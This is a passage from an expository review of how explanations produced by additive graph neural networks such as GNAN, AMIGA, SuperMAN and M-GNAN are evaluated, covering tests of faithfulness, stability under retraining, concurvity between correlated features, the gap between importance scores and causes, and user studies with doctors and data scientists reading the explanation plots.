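The estimated effects were very close to the true ones. The typical error per node (root mean squared error) was 0.088 for the feature effect, 0.037 for the structural effect and 0.065 for the interaction. The true feature effect is typically about 2.3 in size, so its error is about 4%. The curves for effects that aren't in the formula stayed close to zero.

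The predictions were also about as accurate as the noise allows. AMIGA's mean absolute error was 1.02, and even the exact formula would have an error of about 0.98. The reported standard deviation between runs, 0.42, is probably a misprint for 0.04, because a standard deviation of 0.42 would require several runs to have much lower errors than the exact formula.

This is good evidence that training can find the right decomposition from graph totals alone, but the conditions were favourable. The true rule has exactly the form that AMIGA can represent, the features are independent of each other and of the graph, and Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues specified which two motifs the model should use.

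A harder test would use a rule that the model can't represent, such as the earlier rule that only molecules with one carbon and one nitrogen atom are harmful. If the training data happened to include no molecules with two nitrogen atoms, an additive model could fit the data perfectly by giving carbon a score of 0 and nitrogen a score of 1. Its explanation would then be that nitrogen is harmful. The scores would add up, the predictions would be accurate on similar data, and retraining would probably give the same result, but the explanation would be wrong because nitrogen is harmful only in combination with carbon.

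### Finding the houses

Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues also tested explanations on BA-Reg 1 and BA-Reg 2, the artificial datasets with hidden "houses". They ranked the nodes by the absolute value of their scores and calculated an AUROC, the probability that a random house node ranks above a random node outside the houses. For comparison, they explained the black-box network GIN with two post-hoc methods. GNNExplainer learns which nodes to mask, and integrated gradients tracks how the output changes as the features go from zero to their actual values.

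| Model and explanation | AUROC, BA-Reg 1 | AUROC, BA-Reg 2 | Prediction error, BA-Reg 1 | Prediction error, BA-Reg 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIGA | 0.99 | 1.00 | 4.2 | 0.01 |
| GNAN | 0.71 | 0.45 | 372.1 | 8.87 |
| G-NAMRFF | 0.50 | 0.54 | 441.2 | 4.91 |
| GIN, GNNExplainer | 0.94 | 0.72 | 108.4 | 0.17 |
| GIN, integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.22 | 108.4 | 0.17 |

AMIGA's explanations are almost perfect, but the low values for the other two additive models don't show that their scores are unfaithful. Both models predicted the targets badly, so they had probably not learned to recognise houses, and a faithful explanation of such a model shouldn't highlight them.

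GNAN's result may also depend on the choice of score. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues say they used the node score from the GNAN paper, but the formula they give is for the receiving score. The receiving score would credit nodes near a house as well as those in it. They could recalculate the AUROC with source scores without retraining anything.

Ranking by absolute value also makes the AUROC depend on the scores' zero point. If every house node scored 0.2 and every other node −0.3, the scores would separate the two groups perfectly, but the AUROC would be 0. Adding 0.3 to every score would raise it to 1. AMIGA's centring puts zero close to the average node, which helps in BA-Reg 1, where only five of about 25 nodes are in a house. GNAN has no such convention, so its below-chance AUROC of 0.45 could come from an unsuitable zero point.

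Post-hoc methods can give misleading scores even when the model predicts accurately. On BA-Reg 2, GIN predicted the number of houses well, but integrated gradients ranked house nodes far below the other nodes. The number of houses depends on the edges, while integrated gradients only measured the effect of node features.

### Retraining the model and removing features

Real data rarely come with a correct explanation to compare against, but we can still check whether retraining gives the same explanation and whether high-scoring features matter for accuracy. Vlas (2026) did both for GNAN in *Evaluating Graph Neural Additive Networks for Multi-Label Node Classification*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology.

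Vlas adapted GNAN to tasks where a node can have several labels, by replacing the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each label. DBLP is a co-authorship network of 28,702 researchers, with 300 word features and four research areas as labels. PCG is a network of 3,233 proteins, with 32 features and 15 labels. Co-authors in DBLP usually share labels, while neighbouring proteins in PCG usually don't.

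The accuracy measure is average precision (AP), a way of calculating the AUPRC. All values except those for GNAN and guessing come from an earlier benchmark. DeepWalk describes nodes by taking random walks through the graph, and GraphSAGE is a message-passing network that samples neighbours.

| Method | DBLP | PCG |
|---|---|---|
| GNAN | 0.850 | 0.160 |
| Graph convolutional network | 0.893 | 0.210 |
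| GraphSAGE | 0.868 | 0.185 |
| DeepWalk | 0.585 | 0.229 |
| Neural network without the graph | 0.350 | 0.148 |
| Guessing | 0.295 | 0.129 |

GNAN is 4 points behind the best method on DBLP. The thesis's figures also put it slightly below GraphSAGE there, although the thesis describes it as above "GraphSAGE-level methods". On PCG, GNAN is only 3 points better than guessing. Vlas used GNAN's default settings, so tuning could probably improve both results.

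Vlas trained the model three times, each time with a different split of the data, and compared the explanations:

| Check | DBLP | PCG |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the ten most important features | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| Rank correlation of all features' importance | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Correlation of the curves for ρ | 1.00 | −0.26 |
| AP lost by setting the top ten features to zero | 0.399 | 0.003 |
| AP lost by setting ten random features to zero | 0.016 | 0.003 |

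The overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across the two lists. On DBLP, all three runs chose the same ten features out of 300, which would be practically impossible by chance. On PCG, an overlap of 0.37 means that two runs shared five or six of their top ten features. With 32 features in total, they would share about three by chance.

The learned distance functions differ in a similar way. On DBLP, a direct co-author gets 46% of the weight a researcher has in their own prediction, and the weight is close to zero by six steps. On PCG, direct neighbours get 79%, and the curve changes from run to run. Vlas attributes the difference to how often neighbours share labels. That is plausible, but the two datasets also differ in size, features and number of labels, and the thesis leaves a controlled test on artificial graphs to future work.

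The removal test is more convincing on DBLP, where GNAN's AP is 0.555 above guessing and removing ten features lowers it by 0.399, or about 72% of that advantage. Removing features with large scores is expected to change an additive model's output. In this test the changes also made the predictions worse, so the features do carry information about the labels.

On PCG, the top ten features matter no more than random ones, but this comparison has little power. The model's AP could fall by only about 0.03, and ten features drawn at random from 32 will include about three of the top ten on average. The safest conclusion is that the model learned little, so there is little for its scores to explain.

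Retraining is therefore a useful warning test. If the important features change every time, users should not trust the explanation of any single run. A stable explanation can still be wrong, because a model may learn the same misleading pattern each time. Vlas similarly warns that a faithful explanation can reproduce the biases in a dataset. The runs also use the same graph, and if the splits are random, any two share about 60% of their training nodes. On DBLP, nobody can compare the important features with common sense, because the dataset doesn't include the words they stand for.

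### Perturbing blood tests

For Crohn's disease, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues checked SuperMAN's scores by changing the input gradually. They did this once for a model that scores each of the 17 blood tests separately and once for the model with the biological grouping:

1. They collected the features of all the results in one subset.
2. They found the first principal component, which is the direction in which these features vary most.
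3. They moved the features further and further along this direction and recorded how the model's output changed.

In the model with separate scores, faecal calprotectin and platelets raised the predicted risk, while lymphocytes lowered it. In the grouped model, the subset with CRP and faecal calprotectin had the strongest effect.

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues describe this as a quantitative measure of faithfulness, but the test can't fail unless the code contains a mistake. SuperMAN adds up the terms for its subsets, so changing one subset leaves the other terms unchanged. If the term for inflammation rises from 2.0 to 2.6, the output before the sigmoid must rise by 0.6. The curves are useful for showing how one term behaves, but they provide no further evidence that the scores are faithful.

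They also measure something different from importance. A subset that adds 3.0 to nearly every patient's output has a high score but a flat curve, while one that adds between −0.5 and 0.5 depending on the results might have a low score but a steeper curve. A doctor could want to know either the score or the steepness of the curve.

The first principal component may not be the most relevant direction for a group of tests. The features of six types of white blood cell might vary more between cell types than between healthy and ill patients, especially if the features include codes for the type of test. Moving along this component could then turn a neutrophil result into something between a neutrophil and a lymphocyte result, which no laboratory would report.

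### Agreement with medical knowledge

Bechler-Speicher and colleagues also plotted the scores for two randomly selected patients in each medical task. The Crohn's plots highlight faecal calprotectin, platelets and lymphocytes. The intensive-care plots highlight signs of kidney, liver, heart and metabolic problems. The researchers consider both sets of plots consistent with medical knowledge.

This check tests whether the scores are plausible, and it is fairly easy to pass. The paper links almost all of the 17 blood tests to Crohn's disease or inflammation, so nearly any three would have looked sensible. Similarly, kidney, liver, heart and metabolic problems cover much of what intensive-care units monitor. Two patients are also too few to show how often the scores would surprise a doctor.

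For Crohn's disease, Bechler-Speicher and colleagues cite a 2023 study as support for the three markers. That study shares two authors with the SuperMAN paper and also used Danish patients, so the agreement may partly reflect the same population and testing habits. A stronger check would be to have independent gastroenterologists rank the 17 tests before seeing the model's scores, and then compare the two rankings for patients in another country.

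Azzolin and colleagues trained self-explaining networks to produce explanations that closely matched what people expected, even though the networks also relied on features that the explanations left out. An additive network has no separate extractor to train this way, so its scores can't leave out a feature that it uses. But it could still learn a wrong rule whose scores look sensible, as in the nitrogen example.

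Bechler-Speicher and colleagues used such curves to group tests, but this was no more accurate than not grouping them, so there is no support yet for the idea that the curves show which tests belong together.

### What a broader set of tests would show

*AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2026) proposes ten metrics, together called AIM. The metrics measure how well explanations match known patterns, whether they contain enough information for the prediction and no more than necessary, and how much they change when the input or the explanation method's random choices change. They also measure whether the general patterns a model displays affect its explanations of single graphs.

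AIM was applied to networks with supposedly interpretable parts, such as learned prototypes or small pattern graphs. Most of these networks gave explanations no better than those a post-hoc method produced for GIN. On one artificial dataset, GIN's explanations had an overlap of 0.51 with the correct pattern, compared with 0.26 to 0.49 for the four networks with interpretable parts. Changing the displayed patterns often had little effect on the explanations of single graphs, which suggests that the networks didn't rely much on those patterns.

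Neither AIM nor EST has results for an additive network, but we can work out some of them from the formulas:

| Possible failure | Does the additive structure rule it out? |
|---|---|
| The scores don't add up to the output | Yes |
| Reading the same model twice gives different scores | Yes, because reading them involves no random choices |
| The displayed curves have no effect on the explanations | Yes, because the model calculates the scores from them |
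| An irrelevant node gets credit for other nodes' features | Only with source scores in GNAN, or in AMIGA |
| Retraining gives a different explanation | No |
| A small change to the graph changes many scores | No |
| The model has learned a misleading pattern | No |

An explanation can be unstable because the model is, so robustness and faithfulness can conflict. For example, adding an edge between the two ends of a ten-node path makes it a ring. With the values of ρ from the a–b–c example, this raises the source score of each end node by 26%, although no feature has changed. Under AIM, this could count as poor robustness if it changed which nodes ranked highest but not the predicted class. Yet the new scores would be correct, because the end nodes now have more influence on the output. Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026) argue in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference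 Selection* that most methods for explaining graph networks optimise only for faithfulness and so neglect stability and familiar patterns. Their method optimises for all three and lets users choose how to weigh them.

Another test is to feed an explanation back into the network as a new input. According to *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026), self-explaining networks often give a different explanation the second time, with the differences mainly in unimportant edges. Additive networks could also fail this test, because cutting away the rest of the graph changes distances and motif counts.

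The most useful missing check would combine real inputs with a known rule. Researchers could take the blood-test records, keep their gaps and correlations, and generate artificial labels from a rule such as "high CRP matters only when haemoglobin is low". They could then see which blood tests the model scored as important. The correct answer would be known, as it was with the 2,000 random graphs, but the check would also include the correlated features and rules unsuited to the model that make real explanations go wrong.

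## What do exact scores leave out?

An exact score describes one output of one trained model. Readers often misread it, for example as showing how the output would change if the scored part were removed, or whether that part causes the outcome in the real world.

### Deleting a node

In the path a–b–c, node b has a source score of 0, but deleting it lowers the output from 2.9 to 2.0. The sum loses the 0.5 that b's own representation contributed. Nodes a and c also lose the only path between them, so each stops receiving 0.2 from the other.

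| Change | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | |
| Set b's feature terms to zero | 2.9 | 0 |
| Delete b | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Set a's feature terms to zero | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Delete a | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Node b's receiving score of 0.5 doesn't predict the drop of 0.9 either. Node a's source score is close to the drop from deleting a, but only because two side effects nearly cancel. Deleting a removes the 0.2 that a received from c, and it leaves b with a single neighbour, which raises c's weight in b's representation from 0.25 to 0.5.

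These figures use the example's weight of 0 between unconnected nodes, but a GNAN trained as Bechler-Speicher and colleagues describe could learn a different weight. If it were 0.2, deleting b would still leave a and c contributing 0.2 to each other, and the output would fall only to 2.4.

AMIGA has the same limitation. Deleting one corner of a triangle lowers the triangle counts of the other two corners, which changes their scores. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues warn that their motif scores are not the causal effects of deleting the motifs, and they propose controlled changes to graphs as a next step. Testing how such changes affect the model's own predictions is easy, since deleting each atom of a 30-atom molecule in turn takes only 30 extra predictions. The harder problem is that a molecule with one atom removed may be chemically impossible, and the model has never had to make sensible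 predictions for such molecules.

### Ex-GraphRAG: scoring retrieved knowledge

Deletion matters in practice when somebody uses the scores to decide what to throw away. Kor Sade and colleagues tried this with Ex-GraphRAG, which answers questions in these steps:

1. A sentence encoder turns the question into a vector, and the system picks the four entities in a knowledge graph whose vectors are most similar.
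2. The system expands from these four to their neighbours. Single-hop retrieval goes one edge out. Multi-hop retrieval goes up to three, keeping at most five neighbours per node at each step.
3. An algorithm selects a connected subgraph that covers many relevant nodes with few edges. The system merges this with the 200 candidates most similar to the question.
4. M-GNAN encodes the subgraph, and a small network converts the encoding into a vector that the language model receives ahead of its text.
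5. The language model, Llama 3.1 8B, also receives the question and a written description of the subgraph's nodes and edges.

M-GNAN treats each node's whole sentence embedding as one feature group, so each node gets one joint score.

Kor Sade and colleagues tested the system on STaRK-Prime, a set of questions about a biomedical knowledge graph. The table shows Hits@1, the share of questions for which the first answer is correct. GAT is a message-passing network that learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

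| Encoder and text | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| GAT, full text | 0.297 | 0.282 |
| Graph convolutional network, full text | 0.291 | 0.291 |
| GIN, full text | 0.292 | 0.341 |
| M-GNAN, full text | 0.285 | 0.293 |
| M-GNAN, full text with the top 25 nodes highlighted | 0.289 | 0.283 |
| M-GNAN, top 25 nodes only | 0.257 | 0.212 |

M-GNAN is 0.012 behind the best black box in single-hop retrieval and 0.048 behind in multi-hop retrieval. Kor Sade and colleagues attribute the larger gap to GIN's greater expressivity and see it as a trade-off for exact scores. That may be right, but additivity can't be the whole reason, because the other two black boxes also mix nodes non-linearly and did no better than M-GNAN. The results have no error bars, and the single-hop gap could well be chance.

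Keeping only the 25 nodes with the highest scores cut Hits@1 by 9.8% in single-hop retrieval and by 27.6% in multi-hop retrieval. To find out why, Kor Sade and colleagues closely examined one query for tablets or capsules that act on the protein MAPK1. Three of the roughly 200 nodes, MAPK1 and the related proteins MAPK14 and MAP3K4, accounted for about 60% of the total importance, and most of the others had less than 2% each. When the researchers kept only the ten highest-scoring nodes and their direct neighbours, the graph split into disconnected pieces.

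Their explanation is that many low-scoring nodes act as bridges. A drug class may connect a medicine to its target, and a pathway may connect two proteins. M-GNAN scores such nodes near zero, but without them the language model gets a list of entities with no information about how they are related. Node b in the path is one such bridge.

The bridges probably matter, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Cutting about 200 nodes to 25 removes most of the information, whichever nodes are cut. A fair comparison would keep 25 random nodes, the 25 most similar to the question, or 15 top nodes plus ten bridges. A simpler possible reason for the drop is that pruning deleted the answers. The question about MAPK1 asks for medicines, but the three top nodes are all proteins, and the medicines may have scored too low to be among the top 25. Counting how often a correct answer survived pruning would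 show whether this happened.

### From the encoder to the answer

M-GNAN's scores explain only the encoder's output, not the language model's answer. Llama also receives the subgraph as text, so it could answer from that text without using the encoding. The three black-box encoders differ by at most 0.006 in single-hop retrieval, as we would expect if the encoding contributed little. Running Llama on the text alone would show how much the encoding adds to its answers, and therefore how much the scores could explain.

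Whether the scores are exact can also depend on what M-GNAN's shape function returns. In the published formula, it returns one number per node, so the encoding of a whole subgraph would be a single number. If the real encoder returns a vector, as GNAN does when there are several classes, each node contributes a vector. These vectors add up exactly, but turning each one into a single score takes a further rule, such as measuring its length, and lengths generally don't add up.

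Kor Sade and colleagues suggest using the scores to locate errors. They argue that if the high scores go to relevant entities and the answer is still wrong, the fault lies after the encoder. This is a useful first guess, but a high score for MAPK1 shows only that MAPK1 contributed a lot to the encoding, which might still have lost the fact needed for the answer. Removing entities one at a time and asking the question again is slow, but it tests the whole system, so it would be a better way to find out which entities an answer depends on.

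### When two inputs share one effect

Even within a fully additive model, the scores may reflect an arbitrary choice. Suppose that two blood markers, x1 and x2, are always equal in the training data and that the correct output is twice their value. All of these models fit perfectly:

| Model | Scores when both markers are 1 | Output | Output when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2·x1 | 2 and 0 | 2 | 2 |
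| 2·x2 | 0 and 2 | 2 | 0 |
| x1 + x2 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 5·x1 − 3·x2 | 5 and −3 | 2 | 5 |

Every score in the table is exact for its own model. A doctor who read only the last score would think x2 protects patients. Centring the curves doesn't help, because the models differ in slope.

Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) call this concurvity in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*. It occurs when some set of curves, one per feature, sums to zero at every point in the dataset, so we can add the curves to any model without changing its predictions there. In this example the curves are x1 and −x2.

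Real features are seldom identical, but strongly related features can also make a model's individual curves inaccurate. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues, 2026) bounds this error for additive models with two inputs. Let r be the highest correlation that any function of one input can have with any function of the other. The mean squared error of either input's curve is at most 1/(1 − r²) times that of the predictions, excluding noise. This factor is about 5 when r is 0.9 and about 50 when r is 0.99, so a model can predict very well while its individual curves are far off.

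This happens with real data. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained additive models on the COMPAS re-arrest data with different algorithms. Two of the models were about equally accurate, but one showed a strong effect of race and the other showed none. The model that showed none came from an algorithm that tends to use few features, and Chang and colleagues point out that such a model can hide race's effect in features correlated with it.

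*The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) offers a rule of thumb for such disagreements. If two fitting methods give different curves where data are plentiful, at least one hasn't finished training. The rule holds only if the features aren't strongly correlated. If they are, both methods may have finished training and found different solutions.

Correlation is more likely in graphs because connected nodes tend to resemble each other. If every paper in a citation network had exactly the same words as its neighbours, GNAN could move weight from distance 0 to distance 1 without changing any prediction. We then couldn't use the curve for ρ to judge whether a paper's own words matter more than its neighbours'. Real neighbours are similar but not identical, so the data constrain the curve, but perhaps less than we might assume from a smooth plot.

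### What concurvity penalties do

Siems and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective. It is the average absolute correlation between the terms of each pair of features, multiplied by a chosen strength. In the table above, the last two models get the full penalty because their terms are perfectly correlated, while the first two get none, so training moves towards using one marker and ignoring the other.

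The data don't determine which marker that will be. When Siems and colleagues trained networks on two identical features, the penalised networks used one or the other, depending on their random starting values. When the features had a correlation of 0.9, the penalised networks more often used the one that determined the target.

Siems and colleagues trained 60 networks with the penalty and 60 without it on Californian house prices. In the unpenalised networks, the terms for population and number of households largely cancelled each other out, like the 5 and −3 above. The penalty removed this cancellation and made the importance of most features more consistent. But for pairs such as latitude and longitude, the importance split into two clusters, because some networks relied on one coordinate and some on the other. The typical error also rose from about 0.58 to 0.64, an increase nearly as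 large as the gap by which the additive model already trailed an unrestricted deep network on the same data.

The penalty can also make the curves wrong. Suppose the true rule is x1 + x2, where both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. With enough data, an ordinary additive model recovers both effects, because the features sometimes differ. If the curves are straight lines, the only way to avoid correlated terms is to drop a feature. The best model is then 1.9·x1, the same line we would get if x2 had not been recorded. It still explains 95% of the variance, but it nearly doubles the effect of x1 and erases that of x2.

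Pfeuffer and colleagues prove a more general version of this. Forcing one input's term to be uncorrelated with every function of a second input makes the model estimate only the part of the first input's direct effect that the second can't predict. A user may want this when the second input is a sensitive attribute, but it is a different quantity from the direct effect and needs a different label on the plot.

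Uncorrelated terms can still depend on each other. In another test by Siems and colleagues, one feature was the absolute value of the other. The penalty reduced the correlation between the terms from 0.92 to about zero, but one term was still roughly the absolute value of the other. Zhang and colleagues found similar leftover dependence in their example and suggest penalties that also detect non-linear relationships.

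Dropping features can also hurt a model's predictions more for some groups than for others. On census data, Chang and colleagues found that a model using few features had a 5% higher loss overall than one using many, but a 19% higher loss for the smallest racial group. That group had only 271 people, so the exact figure is uncertain. They prefer models that spread an effect over many features, because a reader can then at least see that race is involved. Siems and colleagues note that their penalty doesn't directly force a model to use few features, and they leave its effect on fairness to future work.

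AMIGA penalises the average size of its terms instead. In the marker example, this penalty would rule out 5·x1 − 3·x2, whose terms are needlessly large, but would not distinguish between the other three models.

A simpler remedy is to add the scores of inputs that nearly always move together. All four models disagree about x1 and x2, but in every one the two scores add up to 2. The data determine such a total much better than either score alone. A doctor could therefore add SuperMAN's separate scores for CRP and faecal calprotectin and rely mainly on the total, without training a new model. Splitting the total into separate scores adds no information in such cases. Where the separate scores matter, Zhang and colleagues recommend giving experts several equally accurate models to compare.

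### Scores and causes

Exact scores don't show what causes an outcome. A well-known example is the additive model of pneumonia risk in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), which learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. The usual explanation is that hospitals treated these patients more intensively because doctors knew they were at risk. The score is correct for patients who will get that treatment, but if a hospital used it to decide which patients to send home, patients with asthma could die without the treatment they needed.

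The way people record data can produce similar effects. In the intensive-care data that Chang and colleagues studied, the risk of death dropped sharply where a measure of lung function equaled 332. Doctors often hadn't taken this measurement in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, which was 332. A curve with that dip accurately describes the model and even the dataset, but the dip comes from the filled-in values rather than from any effect of lung function.

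Additive plots make such patterns visible, an advantage over a black box, but they can't show a variable that is missing from the data. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove that if a model omits a variable that affects the outcome, it attributes to the remaining inputs whatever part of that variable's effect they can predict. They demonstrated this by resampling brain scans from the UK Biobank so that age was misleadingly related to heavy drinking. A network given only the scans picked up on age, and its AUROC on balanced test data fell from about 0.70 to 0.62. Adding age as a separate term and training the last layer on different people from those used for the rest of the network recovered most of the loss.

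This correction was possible because the researchers knew everyone's age. Hospitals don't always record why a doctor ordered a blood test, so SuperMAN's score for that test may partly reflect the doctor's suspicion. Rearranging the additive terms can't separate that suspicion from the test result. Experiments are more realistic for molecules. If AMIGA attributes a compound's mutagenicity to bromine, a chemist can make a version without bromine and test whether it still causes mutations.

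### Do people read the plots correctly?

All of this assumes that readers understand the plots. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, tested this assumption with twelve doctors at a German university hospital. The model predicted deaths in intensive care using 34 curves and 34 heatmaps. After watching a ten-minute video, each doctor examined eight of these plots and judged 30 statements about them, such as that risk rises when the breathing rate exceeds a certain value.

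The doctors judged 83% of the statements correctly. Since guessing would give 50%, this is about what we would expect if they knew two thirds of the answers and guessed the rest. Their median rating of their own understanding was "certain". Complicated shapes, weak effects, outliers and uneven bin widths made the plots harder to read. The doctors also disagreed about which plots contradicted medical knowledge and should be removed from the model. This is a problem for using expert inspection to correct an additive model, because the corrected model would depend on which expert inspected it.

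Data scientists did worse at a harder task. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave eleven of them a model trained on census data with planted faults. Six explored an additive model and five used SHAP, a post-hoc method based on Shapley values. Only four of the eleven noticed that someone had filled in missing ages with the average, which caused a spike at age 38. Three noticed that two features recorded the same education level and so shared its importance, as in the marker example. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the plots showed, and many were willing to deploy a model despite suspicious or nonsensical explanations. More experienced participants were less prone to this.

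The two studies are compatible because Hegselmann and colleagues told the doctors what to check, whereas Kaur and colleagues left people to notice faults themselves. Kaur's task is closer to how someone would audit a model. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) has a narrower scope and measures how much mental effort people report when reading line plots of different shapes. Effort is worth reducing, but the doctors' confident mistakes suggest that people can find a plot easy to read and still be misled by it.

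These studies used ordinary tables of features. Readers of a graph explanation also have to understand distances, motifs or mixed features. Kor Sade and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether their scores help people check a language model's answers. A first study could show chemists GNAN's drawings of molecules and ask them to predict how the model's output would change if an atom changed type or disappeared. Many would probably expect no change from removing an atom with a score of zero.
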